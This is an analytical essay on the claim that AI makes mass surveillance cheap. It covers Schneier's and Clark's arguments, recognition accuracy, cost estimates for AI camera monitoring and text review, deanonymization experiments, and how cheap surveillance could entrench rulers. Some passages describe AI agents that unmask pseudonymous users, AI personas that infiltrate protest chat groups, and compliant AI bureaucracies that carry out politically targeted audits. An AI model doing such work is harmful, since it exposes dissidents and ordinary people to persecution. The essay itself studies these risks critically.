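# The argument that AI makes mass surveillance cheap, and what it implies for authoritarian rule

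## What the argument claims and who makes it

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of a whole population rather than chosen suspects. For most of history, few governments could afford much of it because they had to pay people to follow suspects, listen to tapes and read letters. Since the late 2010s, a number of writers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) removes this limit and thereby strengthens authoritarian rule. Two who often make this argument are Bruce Schneier and Jack Clark. Schneier is an American security technologist who publishes the blog Schneier on Security. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes Import AI, a newsletter that summarizes AI research and comments on why it matters.

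Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Watching people takes human labour, and because that labour costs money, nobody watches most people.
2. AI can do the labour. It can go through video, recordings and text and pick out who did or said what.
3. Monitoring everyone therefore becomes affordable.
4. Governments that can afford to monitor everyone will do so.
5. Rulers who monitor everyone gain control over the people they rule.

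Steps 1 to 3 concern cost, and the relevant evidence is wages, computing prices and error rates. Steps 4 and 5 concern politics. Critics attack the two parts separately, since a person can accept that watching has become cheap and still doubt that knowing more makes a ruler more secure, or accept that surveillance helps rulers stay in power but doubt that AI has lowered its price by much. Step 3 also assumes that watchers' wages were the main expense, and its proponents seldom defend this assumption. If cameras, access to data and the police who act on a report cost as much as the watchers did, free watching would reduce the total cost without making mass surveillance affordable.

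### Footage that nobody watched

The idea that interpretation was the expensive part of surveillance predates today's chatbots. Stanley (2019) applied it to video in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The United States already had many cameras (one for every 8.1 people, according to a 2014 industry study Stanley cites), but nobody looked at most of the footage. Most of it showed nothing of interest, and people are bad at monitoring it. Justice Department experts warned that after 20 minutes of watching monitors, most people's attention has dropped well below an acceptable level. Following one person from camera to camera also took "concentrated human time and effort" because the cameras belonged to many separate owners.

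The protection this gave is usually called practical obscurity, meaning that information about a person exists but costs too much to find or interpret. Stanley took the phrase from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision and predicted that the protection would not last, because analysing video would become as cheap as collecting it. No agency would hire enough people to watch every camera, but software could do the same work. Stanley compared the change to cooling water, which only gets slightly colder between 40 and 35 degrees Fahrenheit but turns to ice by 30. Software would constantly evaluate everyone who walked past a camera, whereas previously somebody might have checked the recording after a robbery.

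This was a forecast, and Stanley said that some of the necessary tasks, such as matching a pedestrian across cameras, were still hard for computers. Schneier discussed the report in the month it appeared. Schneier on Security's *AI Has Made Video Surveillance Automated and Terrifying* says that computers can do the labour of watching all the video without getting tired or distracted or needing pay.

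### From video to conversation

In December 2023, Schneier extended the reasoning from pictures to conversations. *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, published on Schneier on Security, rests on a distinction between surveillance and spying, which he illustrates with a private detective. A detective who spies on someone plants a bug, taps the phone and reports what the person said, while one who conducts surveillance reports where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought.

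The internet made surveillance cheap, but spying stayed expensive because someone still had to listen to recorded conversations and make sense of them. Phones log locations and credit cards log purchases as part of their normal operation, and companies kept more of these records as storage and processing got cheaper. Spyware from firms such as NSO Group can let a government into a target's phone, but, as Schneier points out, a person still has to sort through the data it collects. China's censors could block posts that contained particular words, but the method was crude and people easily got around it.

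According to this argument, surveillance has changed because language models can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. An agency that has stored everything can also search its old recordings, even if it had no suspect in mind when it made them. With location data, an analyst can already search for every pair of phones that moved toward each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, which is a sign of a secret meeting. With stored conversations, the analyst could ask who has talked about a subject in the past month, or whether anybody told a certain person to do what they did. To map an organization, the analyst could look for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, and then for everyone those people pass the instructions on to.

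Schneier concedes that the tools "miss things that are important" and get other things wrong, but replies that humans do too, and that software, unlike a human listener, can run in millions of copies and is improving quickly. This is reasonable as a comparison between one listener and one model, but it doesn't address what a small error rate does across a whole population. The essay also gives no prices. Its argument depends on conversations being recorded. Schneier observes that voice assistants already listen all the time but that nobody yet saves the conversations, so cheap analysis still needs access to them, which depends on companies and laws as much as on AI.

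Schneier argues from precedent that governments will use the capability (step 4). Governments already practise mass surveillance, legislators have done nothing to limit it, and he sees no reason why spying would go differently. But he says a law could prohibit mass spying, so step 4 is a political prediction that a legislature could prove wrong.

Search in plain language has since reached video. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) quotes a Financial Times article on tools that intelligence officers use. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while newer ones accept a description, such as two men handing a bag to each other or a vehicle with a fresh coat of paint. The ACLU made much the same observation in a 2025 update to its argument, and added that such models may increasingly run on local machines, without connecting to the large AI companies'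 servers. If so, a company that prohibited this use of its models could not stop someone from doing it with a local copy.

Punishment also takes labour, and Schneier has recently extended the argument to cover it. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes systems that would work like speed cameras for any rule. They would detect a person littering or jaywalking, add the offence to that person's official record and issue the fine immediately. The systems described are possible rather than in use, but they answer part of the objection that somebody must still act on what surveillance finds.

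Others now make the cost argument as though it were common knowledge. *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI facial recognition* (Biometric Update, May 2026) noted that a drone that follows a person automatically reduces the labour surveillance needs. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the Dwarkesh Podcast's host argued that AI structurally favours mass surveillance. The host was responding to a dispute in which the US Department of War had declared Anthropic, Clark's company, a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

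### What Clark says outright

Clark, unlike Schneier, has never written an essay devoted to the argument. He makes it in short comments on research papers, often a paragraph or less. In *Import AI 480*, from late 2026, he says he finds it helpful to read a paper while asking how an intelligence agency would use it, a habit that explains many of these comments.

Clark (2025) made the most explicit comment in July 2025, in *Import AI 419*, while discussing CrowdTrack, a dataset from Fudan University in China for testing software that tracks pedestrians. He wrote that the overhead of building and running a large police state is one of the things that make authoritarianism expensive, and that AI makes large-scale surveillance "much, much cheaper". He added that twentieth-century dictators would have fantasized about such surveillance but could never fully fund it. These remarks cover the whole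 cost half of the argument. His label for the item, "scalable authoritarianism", suggests the political half, but he does not argue for it there.

Clark offers little evidence for his comment. He gives no cost figures, and CrowdTrack is a test for researchers, not a product that has saved a police force money. He calls such datasets a symptom of falling costs, which seems about right.

His earlier remarks about cost are briefer and concern different costs. In October 2021, *Import AI 271* covered person re-identification (re-ID), which means recognizing the same person on different cameras, with or without knowing who it is. Clark found it scary because it "enables low-cost surveillance" through the CCTV cameras that cities already have, so the saving he had in mind was at least partly on equipment. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 201*, suggested that computer-generated training images could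 eventually make surveillance technology cheaper to develop. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 200*, said only that re-ID that still works when people change clothes would "change the costs" of surveillance. Of these remarks, only the 2025 comment addresses the expense of running a police state, which includes paying people to watch.

There are two passing remarks on the political half of the argument, both by Clark. In *Import AI 256*, Clark (2021) gave "making surveillance cheap" as an example of what AI does in war, and added that people use tools of war more when they become cheaper, as happened with the AK-47 rifle. This is a reason to believe step 4, although the precedent is a weapon rather than a surveillance tool. In issue 200, Clark worried that drones in domestic surveillance might "heighten existing asymmetries of power", which comes close to step 5.

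Clark does not state the thesis in several other issues, though a reader who already knows it could easily read it into them. *Import AI 252* (June 2021) calls gait recognition, which identifies people by the way they walk, a frontier of surveillance that deserves more attention. *Import AI 273* (November 2021) discusses re-ID on images degraded by rain, frost or blur, and remarks that governments already use re-ID widely. In *Import AI 205*, Clark (2020) describes a camera from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision that runs face recognition and several other algorithms, and imagines a "surveillance operating system" that would join such products together. Clark treats the technology as important and spreading in these issues, and mentions cheap sensors in the Hikvision item, but he does not say in any of them that AI has replaced the cost of human watchers.

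The gait and re-ID papers that Clark picks come mostly from Chinese universities, but surveillance tasks made up a small share of Chinese computer-vision research in 2019. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, counted English-language papers from 2015 to 2019. About 6 percent of Chinese computer-vision papers dealt with surveillance tasks in 2019, compared with 4 percent in the United States and the European Union and 7 to 8 percent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Re-ID research was more concentrated in China. Total output rose from 150 papers a year to almost 600, and Chinese researchers produced 56 percent of them.

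### How the software recognizes people

Whether AI can do the watchers' work (step 2) depends heavily on how well software tells people apart. Face recognition, gait recognition and re-ID use different parts of the picture, but the calculation is similar in all of them. A neural network f turns an image or a short stretch of video, x, into a list of numbers f(x), often several hundred of them. Developers train the network on labelled pictures, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare two images x and y, the system computes a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

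s(x, y) = f(x) · f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖)

The score s runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer resemblance. The operator chooses a threshold t, and the system declares a match whenever s is at least t.

Suppose a face in a railway station scores 0.62 against the photograph of a wanted man. The system raises an alert if the threshold is 0.60, but not if it is 0.70. An alert is a false positive if the traveller is somebody else, and the lack of one is a false negative if he is the wanted man. In practice, some pairs of pictures of different people score higher than some pairs of the same person, so raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. Reducing both takes better images or a better network.

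For this reason, a single accuracy figure can mislead. Papers on re-ID often report top-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the highest-scoring candidate is the right person. In the standard tests, the right person is always among the candidates. A street camera may never record the person being sought, and top-1 accuracy doesn't measure how often the system would flag a stranger.

Face recognition needs a database of named faces and a reasonably sharp picture taken from near the front, and with those it works very well. KUNC's *Civil rights advocates say laws need to catch up with AI technology* (2023) reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had measured an algorithm from the company IDEMIA at 99.88 percent accuracy, but cautioned that camera resolution and lighting affect results outside the test. Covering the face used to make recognition much harder.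 Clark (2017), in *Import AI*, described a system that identified people wearing a cap, scarf and glasses 55 percent of the time against plain backgrounds and 43 percent against busy ones. Masks became common in much of the world during the pandemic, and Clark reported that by 2021 ten teams were competing to recognize masked faces.

Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reported that facial recognition errors still lead to wrongful arrests in the United States. Matthew van der Merwe's policy column in *Import AI 205* described an early case, in which Michigan police arrested a man and held him overnight after software wrongly matched him to footage of a robbery. But a study that Clark summarized in 2021 found that commercial face-recognition services were far more accurate than untrained humans and no more biased. At least for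 faces, this supports Schneier's reply that human watchers make mistakes too.

Gait recognition needs video of a person taking several steps, and recordings of known people's walks for comparison. It can work from behind, or at a distance where the face is only a few pixels wide. But a heavy coat or a bag changes the person's outline, and the same walk looks different from the front and from the side. To deal with camera angle, researchers at Zhejiang University built the dataset described in *Import AI 252*, animating 10,000 artificial walkers and rendering each from 44 viewpoints. Training on these images helped systems recognize people in real footage.

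Whole-body re-identification (re-ID) needs no database of names, only two or more cameras, and it can combine face, gait, build and clothing. Clothing is the weak point, because a network can score well by matching clothes. The 2020 study behind Clark's remark about changing costs tested this with 17,138 images of 152 people in 478 outfits. Top-1 accuracy was around 70 percent when the clothes had appeared in the training data, and 25 to 30 percent when the person wore something new. Clark wasn't worried yet, but expected larger datasets to produce much better scores. By 2026, the searches that the Financial Times listed included one for a person who has changed clothes several times in a day. Someone evidently thinks the problem can be solved, though the search option doesn't show how accurate the results are.

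Poor images and crowds also make re-ID harder. Researchers covered in *Import AI 273* applied about 20 kinds of damage, including rain, frost and blur, to five standard re-ID datasets, and found that good results on clean images did not predict good results on damaged ones. CrowdTrack, with more than 5,000 tracked paths in 33 videos, includes building sites where everyone wears the same workwear and a helmet. In July 2025 Clark took CrowdTrack as a sign that software could handle most forms of video surveillance but still had difficulty following several people through a fast-moving crowd. Aerial cameras add steep angles and long distances, and *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys a decade of research on the problem.

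## How much cheaper AI makes watching people

How much software saves depends on which part of the work it takes over. Surveillance involves collecting data, interpreting it and acting on what it reveals. If a government watches N people and acts against F of them, its total cost is roughly

C = N(c + i) + Fa

where c is the cost of collecting data on one person, i the cost of interpreting it, and a the cost of acting against one person. AI mainly lowers i. It can also raise F, because a government that reads more of its data will probably find more people it wants to pursue.

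### Collecting data

Tracking a person's location became hundreds of times cheaper before today's AI existed. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what it would cost US federal agents to follow one suspect's car secretly and continuously. They based the scenario on *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days.

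Wages made up most of the cost of following a suspect. Bankston and Soltani put an FBI agent's pay and benefits at about $131,000 for 2,600 working hours a year, or $50 an hour. Secretly following a suspect's car takes five cars with an agent in each, so that one is in position whichever way the suspect turns. Each car costs $5 an hour to run, which brings the total to $275 an hour. A radio beeper hidden on the suspect's car lets two agents follow in a single vehicle, for $105 an hour plus $200 to fit and remove the device. With a GPS tracker, nobody has to follow the car, and the cost is $200 to fit and remove the device plus $40 a month.

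| Method | Cost for 28 days | Multiple of GPS cost |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit by five cars | $184,800 | 770 |
| Radio beeper | $70,760 | 295 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | 1 |
| Location data from a phone company | $30 to $2,800 | 0.1 to 12 |

The tracker also let the FBI follow far more people at once. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use when the court ruled. Following that many suspects with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 it employed.

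Based on these figures, Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new surveillance technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches under the US Constitution, would then apply. They reasoned that high costs had protected people much as a law would, so the law should compensate when technology removes those costs. The beeper costs a little over a third as much as five-car pursuit and would not trigger the rule, while the GPS tracker easily would. They conceded that the tenfold line was "somewhat arbitrary", but they wanted a test that was simple for courts to apply.

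They left out the cost of equipment, because an agency spreads it over many cases, and the cost of reviewing the data. Reviewing one suspect's data may only mean looking at a map, but reviewing a whole population's could take more labour than any agency has. AI lowers the cost of this review. The 770-fold saving is therefore an earlier example of a technology cutting costs by removing labour, but it doesn't measure how much AI saves.

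Leaving out the cost of equipment also matters more for cameras than for trackers, because someone has to buy and install them, but the buyer is often not the government. Flock Safety sells networked cameras and licence plate readers in the United States. The ACLU quotes its chief executive as saying that neighbourhoods, motels and hospitals might pay for a camera, but that usually only the police look at it. According to Fortune (2026), thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search and share Flock's data. Even a very wide search takes an officer almost no effort, and Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026) described an officer who ran one and typed "LMAO" as the reason. But the police can lose this access, and dozens of cities and agencies have ended their relationships with Flock.

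### Interpreting video

In March 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost for AI to watch every security camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras and a model that looks at one frame from each every ten seconds. Models process text and images in units called tokens, and companies charge by the token. Patel assumed 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens, which he said was enough to run a fairly good open model.

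A year contains 3,153,600 ten-second intervals, so each camera produces about 3.15 billion tokens. That costs $315 per camera, or $31.5 billion for all of them. The result depends heavily on the frame rate and the price:

| One frame every | Per camera at $0.10 | All cameras at $0.10 | All cameras at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $3,154 | $315 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 10 seconds | $315 | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
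| Minute | $53 | $5.3 billion | $0.5 billion |

Suppose a guard costs $20 an hour and watches ten screens. Watching one camera around the clock then costs $17,520 a year, about 55 times Patel's figure. If the software checked one frame per second, it would be only about five and a half times cheaper than the guard, short of Bankston and Soltani's tenfold threshold. Checking one frame every ten seconds could miss two people exchanging a bag, though probably not a crowd gathering in a square.

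A government could also watch a single city instead of the whole country. Moscow has nearly 300,000 surveillance cameras, and on Patel's assumptions a model could process the footage from all of them for about $95 million a year.

Patel expected the US bill to fall tenfold every year, to about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, because a given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks had fallen at rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, so Patel's assumption is near the cautious end of that range. But the fastest falls were recent, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would continue. Answering PhD-level science questions, which one benchmark tests, is also a very different task from describing a street scene.

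List prices have fallen much more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices in the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, so a tenfold fall takes more than three and a half years. At that rate, Patel's $31.5 billion would still be about $2.5 billion in March 2030, whereas a tenfold yearly fall would bring it to about $3 million. Du's trend line fits the data loosely. It also understates how fast the price of a fixed level of ability fell, because cheap models also got better, so an agency content to use last year's model benefits from the faster rate.

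Prices at the bottom of the market also seem to be falling more slowly. Google was already selling a model for $0.10 per million tokens in February 2025, a year before Patel used the same price. Du's index of the quality that a given price buys rose about fourfold during 2024 but less than 4 percent during 2025, a change Du called "market stabilization". Two models sold for $0.01 in March 2026, though models that cheap may not interpret images well enough. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, calculated that Google's prices triple each year from one model to the next, but a camera network has little need for the newest model. It seems reasonable to expect the bill to keep falling, but not to count on it falling tenfold every year until 2030.

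Patel's figure covers only the tokens that a model reads. It leaves out several other expenses:

- **Access.** Most of the 100 million cameras belong to private owners, and the government would have to buy, demand or hack its way into them. Flock's network, which police can already search, has about 120,000 cameras.
- **Transmission and storage.** If a frame takes up 100 kilobytes, one camera sends about 315 gigabytes a year. A home internet connection could carry that, so sending sampled frames is probably a minor expense. Keeping full video for later searches would take much more space.
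- **Written output.** The model has to write down what it sees, and companies charge for that too.
- **Checking alerts.** Suppose each camera raises one alert a day and a person on $20 an hour takes a minute to check it. This adds about $122 per camera per year, more than a third of Patel's $315. If tokens fell to $0.01 per million, checking would cost nearly four times as much as the computing.

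Access seems the most serious omission because cheaper computing doesn't provide it. The cost of checking also matters because checking requires the human labour that AI was supposed to replace.

A system built with the police in Rochester, New York, shows how much human work might remain when AI screens video. The department has more than 90,000 body-camera recordings. In *OmniEye*, Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) ran an open model on a sample of 1,000. They split the recordings into 30-second windows, and the model used the sound and one frame per second to label 67.4 percent of the windows boring, 29.1 percent possibly interesting and 3.5 percent essential to watch. Judging by the sample, the full archive holds nearly 11,000 hours of video, or about five years of full-time viewing for one person. Reviewers would save about 97 percent of that time if they watched only the essential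 windows, but they would still have to watch about a third of the footage if they included the possibly interesting ones.

Either figure holds only if the labels are right. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reported that in one out of four cases, models failed to identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. A department that cares about those details can't safely skip all the footage the software labels as boring.

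The Rochester system can run on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It had to work on local hardware because many jurisdictions don't allow police to send such footage to an outside company. Once a department owns the card, it pays only for electricity and upkeep, not for each token. The card is slow, though. Keita and colleagues measured about nine output tokens per second before they sped the process up, and the bottleneck was writing the descriptions, not processing the images.

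Agencies can also search for something specific without processing all their footage in advance. *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article that Schneier on Security quoted on plain-language video search, describes one such search. Israeli intelligence searched millions of hours of footage from Tehran's cameras to help locate a meeting of Iran's leaders in February 2026. Iran had hacked cameras in Israel too, but made limited use of them because it could not process the continuous stream of images. Since both countries had footage and differed in their ability to interpret it, this is good evidence that interpretation was the bottleneck.

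A co-founder of Airis, which sells such tools, said that AI had cut this kind of work "from days to minutes" within the past year. This is a vendor's claim, and it concerns time rather than money. Israel also combined the video with other intelligence, including human sources, so the software did not replace its spies. During the war in Gaza, Israel and its allies devoted vast resources, including gait analysis, to finding the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, but Israeli forces eventually killed him in what the military described as a chance encounter.

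Ordinary police forces have similar tools. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that US police had used Flock's system at least hundreds of times to look for people by description, such as "person on skateboard", with some searches covering many hundreds of cameras. A WIRED investigation, summarized in TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, also found a watch list that monitors part of a city until someone who fits a description appears. Both features need full video cameras, which many of Flock's plate readers are not. Another Flock tool can connect plate scans with arrest records, emergency call logs and commercial identity databases, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. Detectives could already check each of these sources by hand, so the tool saves the hours it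 takes to combine them.

### Interpreting text

Text is far cheaper to process than video. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, host Patrick McKenzie gave the example of the suspicious activity reports that US banks must file about their customers. The government receives about 4 million a year, and McKenzie said almost nobody reads them. If a report averages 2,000 tokens, a model at Patel's price could read a year's worth for $800, about what it costs to watch two and a half cameras. Even a model a hundred times more expensive would do it for $80,000. McKenzie also pointed out that a shortage of translators used to limit how many foreign messages an agency could read, and that models have largely removed this limit.

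The best measurements concern deanonymization, or linking a pseudonymous account to a real person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked AI agents with web access to identify each person. The agents correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent. They named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest, so 90 percent of the names they gave were right.

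Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers said the same job could take a human investigator hours. Two hours at Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour would cost $100, so the agents were perhaps 25 to 100 times cheaper per attempt. An agency could try a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million.

A second method compared 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, without searching the web. When set so that 99 percent of its matches were right, it identified 45.1 percent of the people. An older technique, which researchers first used on Netflix film ratings, identified 0.1 percent. The older technique needs information sorted into categories such as employer and city, whereas a language model can use whatever people mention in their posts.

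These people were probably easier to identify than most. The researchers needed to know who each user was, so they chose users who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. Such people have little reason to hide and may mention their jobs, cities and projects freely. Someone who wants to stay anonymous would probably be more careful, and removing a name from a profile does not make the posts any more careful. Every person in the second test also had a matching account among the candidates, which a real investigator could not assume.

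Other tests by Lermen and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. They tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, and identified nine, with two apparent mistakes. When they split Reddit users' posts by film forum and tried to match the halves, they matched only 2.8 percent of users at 99 percent precision. People who wrote more were much easier to match. At 90 percent precision, they matched 3.1 percent of users whose two halves had one film in common, and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more.

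Larger populations make the task harder, but only gradually. In the LinkedIn test at 90 percent precision, meaning 90 percent of the method's answers were correct, the share of people found fell from 68.3 percent among 1,000 candidates to 55.2 percent among 89,000. Extending the trend gives about 45 percent for a million candidates, though no one has tested this. By one calculation from another Reddit test, the method could still find about 9 percent of the matches at the same precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

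The researchers stressed that the models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but at lower cost. Their experiment is close to a direct test of the claim that AI can do the watchers' work cheaply, and the claim holds up well for people who post a lot under a pseudonym. It is harder to tell how much governments save in practice, because outsiders have estimates and experiments but no agency's accounts. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concluded that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of data, but do so almost entirely in secret.

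### Acting on the results

Once software has produced a list of names, someone has to act on it. Flock's chief executive called the police his company's real users because they're "the only ones that can make an arrest". AI has done the least to reduce the cost of this stage, which requires officers to make arrests, lawyers and judges to conduct trials, and guards to staff prisons day and night.

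McKenzie said that when the United States set up the bank reporting system around 1980, the federal government could handle only about 100 complex prosecutions a year. He thinks the public tolerated the system partly because people assumed prosecutors would use that limited capacity on drug traffickers and terrorists. A model can now read all 4 million reports, but that doesn't give the government any more courtrooms. If one report in a thousand justified a prosecution, there would be 4,000 cases, 40 times the capacity McKenzie described.

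AI saves some work in preparing a case. Prosecutors used to search seized documents for swear words and the names of crimes, hoping to find an admission nearby. According to McKenzie, models can now read every page and flag passages that suggest a guilty state of mind. But getting a warrant still takes time, because an officer has to write down the reasons and persuade a judge to sign. McKenzie expects governments to search much more often where the law lets them do so without a warrant.

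Some penalties need much less labour because an official can impose them by changing a record. The automatic fines that Schneier has imagined would work this way, and visa cancellations already do. In early 2025, the US government reportedly used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". But if a student whose visa is cancelled refuses to leave, officers still have to find and detain them.

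Patel predicts that within 20 years AIs will make up 99 percent of the workforce in government, the military and the private sector, including police officers and soldiers. That would also make it cheaper to act on the results of surveillance, but it depends on robots that can make arrests and guard prisoners. The falling price of tokens is weak evidence about when those robots will arrive or what they will cost.

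## The case that cheap surveillance strengthens authoritarian rule

Arrests, trials and prisons still require staff, so a government that can read everything can't punish everyone it catches. The case that cheap surveillance helps rulers (step 5 of the argument) therefore rests on effects that require little punishment. People who think the government is watching may keep quiet. Police who know who is planning a protest can stop it while it is small. And a ruler who uses software instead of informants and analysts depends on fewer people who might refuse an order or leak it.

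### Deterrence

Someone deciding whether to join an illegal march might weigh its value against the expected penalty, which is the chance that police identify them multiplied by the severity of the punishment. If police identify one marcher in a hundred and fine each person they identify $500, the expected penalty is $5. If cameras identify half the marchers, the same fine produces an expected penalty of $250. If that scares most people into staying at home, the government has few fines to collect, so it can deter people without much capacity to punish them, as long as they know about the cameras.

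Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney, in their July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, call chilling effects the most urgent danger of AI surveillance. They draw on Penney's book *Chilling Effects*, which explains how surveillance, personalization, uncertainty and authority each lead people to censor themselves and conform. The effects add up, and Schneier and Penney expect AI to combine all four. One of their examples is Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job, could not repay his loans and was blacklisted. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognized him at a major intersection, and a large billboard displayed his face, name and ID number and labeled him untrustworthy, which also showed everyone else there what the cameras could do.

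Their longer-term worry is about social change. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use were first seen as immoral and illegal, then accepted but still illegal, and finally accepted and legal. This was possible only because some people broke the rules and others saw that it did little harm. If surveillance prevents such rule-breaking, a society might never learn which of its rules it would rather drop.

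Schneier and Penney's essay explains how chilling works but doesn't measure how much of it there is. They also say that AI surveillance has no real historical precedent, which makes its eventual effect hard to estimate from past cases. Recent protests suggest the effect is partial. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), compares how governments in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia use surveillance to raise the personal and professional risks of protesting without formally banning it. Protesters there have continued, but they have adapted by hiding their identities, splitting into smaller groups and choosing when to be visible. A scattered and masked movement may find it harder to recruit.

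Surveillance probably deters people most where punishments are already severe. Hong Kong has treated much peaceful political activity as a crime since 2020, and the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13* mentions a man who got 14 months in prison for wearing a T-shirt with a protest slogan. With penalties like that, even a modest rise in the chance of being identified would be a strong deterrent. The foundation warns that facial recognition from the air could raise that chance.

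### Disruption

A protest usually starts with a few people who pick a date, set up a chat group and persuade others to come. Arresting them early takes far fewer officers than dispersing a crowd, so it suits a police force with plenty of information but few officers. Unlike deterrence, this tactic works best when the surveillance is secret, because organizers who know that police are reading their messages will change how they communicate.

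Police have used Sfera, the Moscow metro's face-recognition payment system, to identify people who took part in earlier anti-government protests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. The article summarizes *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which examines Sfera and five other AI systems. Police can thus use a fare-payment system to find out who has protested and where they travel.

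Democracies also surveil protesters. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12* reported that during mass youth protests in India over leaked exam papers, police scanned the crowds from vans with 360-degree cameras and checked faces against police databases. Activists are challenging this in court. The protests were already large by then, so the vans did not prevent them, but the images could help police find the organizers of the next protest.

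The more ambitious version, in which police learn of a protest before it happens, remains mostly hypothetical. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines US federal agents preparing for demonstrations against immigration raids. The agents buy commercial data that links anonymous accounts to names. Hundreds of AI-run personas, each with months of plausible posts, join the Signal and Telegram groups where residents make plans, so the government knows who is coming before the march begins. Ball says the technology for all this exists. The personas would probably save the most labour, since infiltrating a group used to take an undercover officer.

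Ball, who helped report Edward Snowden's revelations about the US National Security Agency (NSA), contrasts this scenario with the agency's record. After spending billions on bulk collection, the NSA could point to one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab that the programme had helped to detect. He thinks the agency collected more than it could analyse. The data may also have contained few plots, in which case better analysis would not have helped much. Protest organizers are more numerous than terrorists and less careful, so a government looking for them might have more success. As *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Anastasopoulos and Lian, points out, it would still face the trade-off between missing organizers and flagging innocent people.

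### Replacing and watching the staff

In East Germany, 1 percent of the population were informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the secret police, the Stasi. Barak (2026), in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, uses this figure to show how much cooperation such a regime needed. In a country of about 16 million, that was roughly 160,000 people, any of whom might lie, warn a friend or lose interest. Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who was giving his own opinions, argues that AI could supply a bureaucracy that is loyal to whoever trains or prompts the models and would not leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order.

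Barak's example is the US tax agency. If AI agents did its work, its leaders could open investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. Training each agent to refuse improper orders might not prevent this, because an agent given one name to audit may be unable to tell why that person was chosen. A human auditor who reads the news may notice that the people under investigation all belong to the opposition. Barak thinks that current models are at or near the level needed for much of this work.

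A simple model shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose that an illegal order needs n officials to carry it out, that each of them independently refuses or leaks it with probability q, and that one refusal or leak is enough to stop it. The order then succeeds with probability

P = (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each official has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing or leaking an order, and a single refusal or leak defeats it. An order that needs 10 officials then succeeds 90 percent of the time, one that needs 100 succeeds 37 percent of the time, and one that needs 1,000 almost never does. The exact figures don't mean much, because real officials influence one another and many leaks stop nothing. But a ruler would still have reason to want fewer subordinates, even if each is quite loyal.

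Replacing surveillance staff with software leaves control with fewer people, even if it catches nobody new. If software identified exactly the same dissidents as informants had, the ruler would no longer have to pay the informants, keep them loyal or worry about what they might reveal, and could give orders that they would have refused.

A ruler can also keep human officials and watch them more closely. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. Governments now collect more data on their own officials, and AI can merge records once kept in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish people they consider disloyal. In the model above, this lowers q instead of n. This seems to be the nearer danger, because AI would only need to search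 personnel records and messages, not do the officials' jobs.

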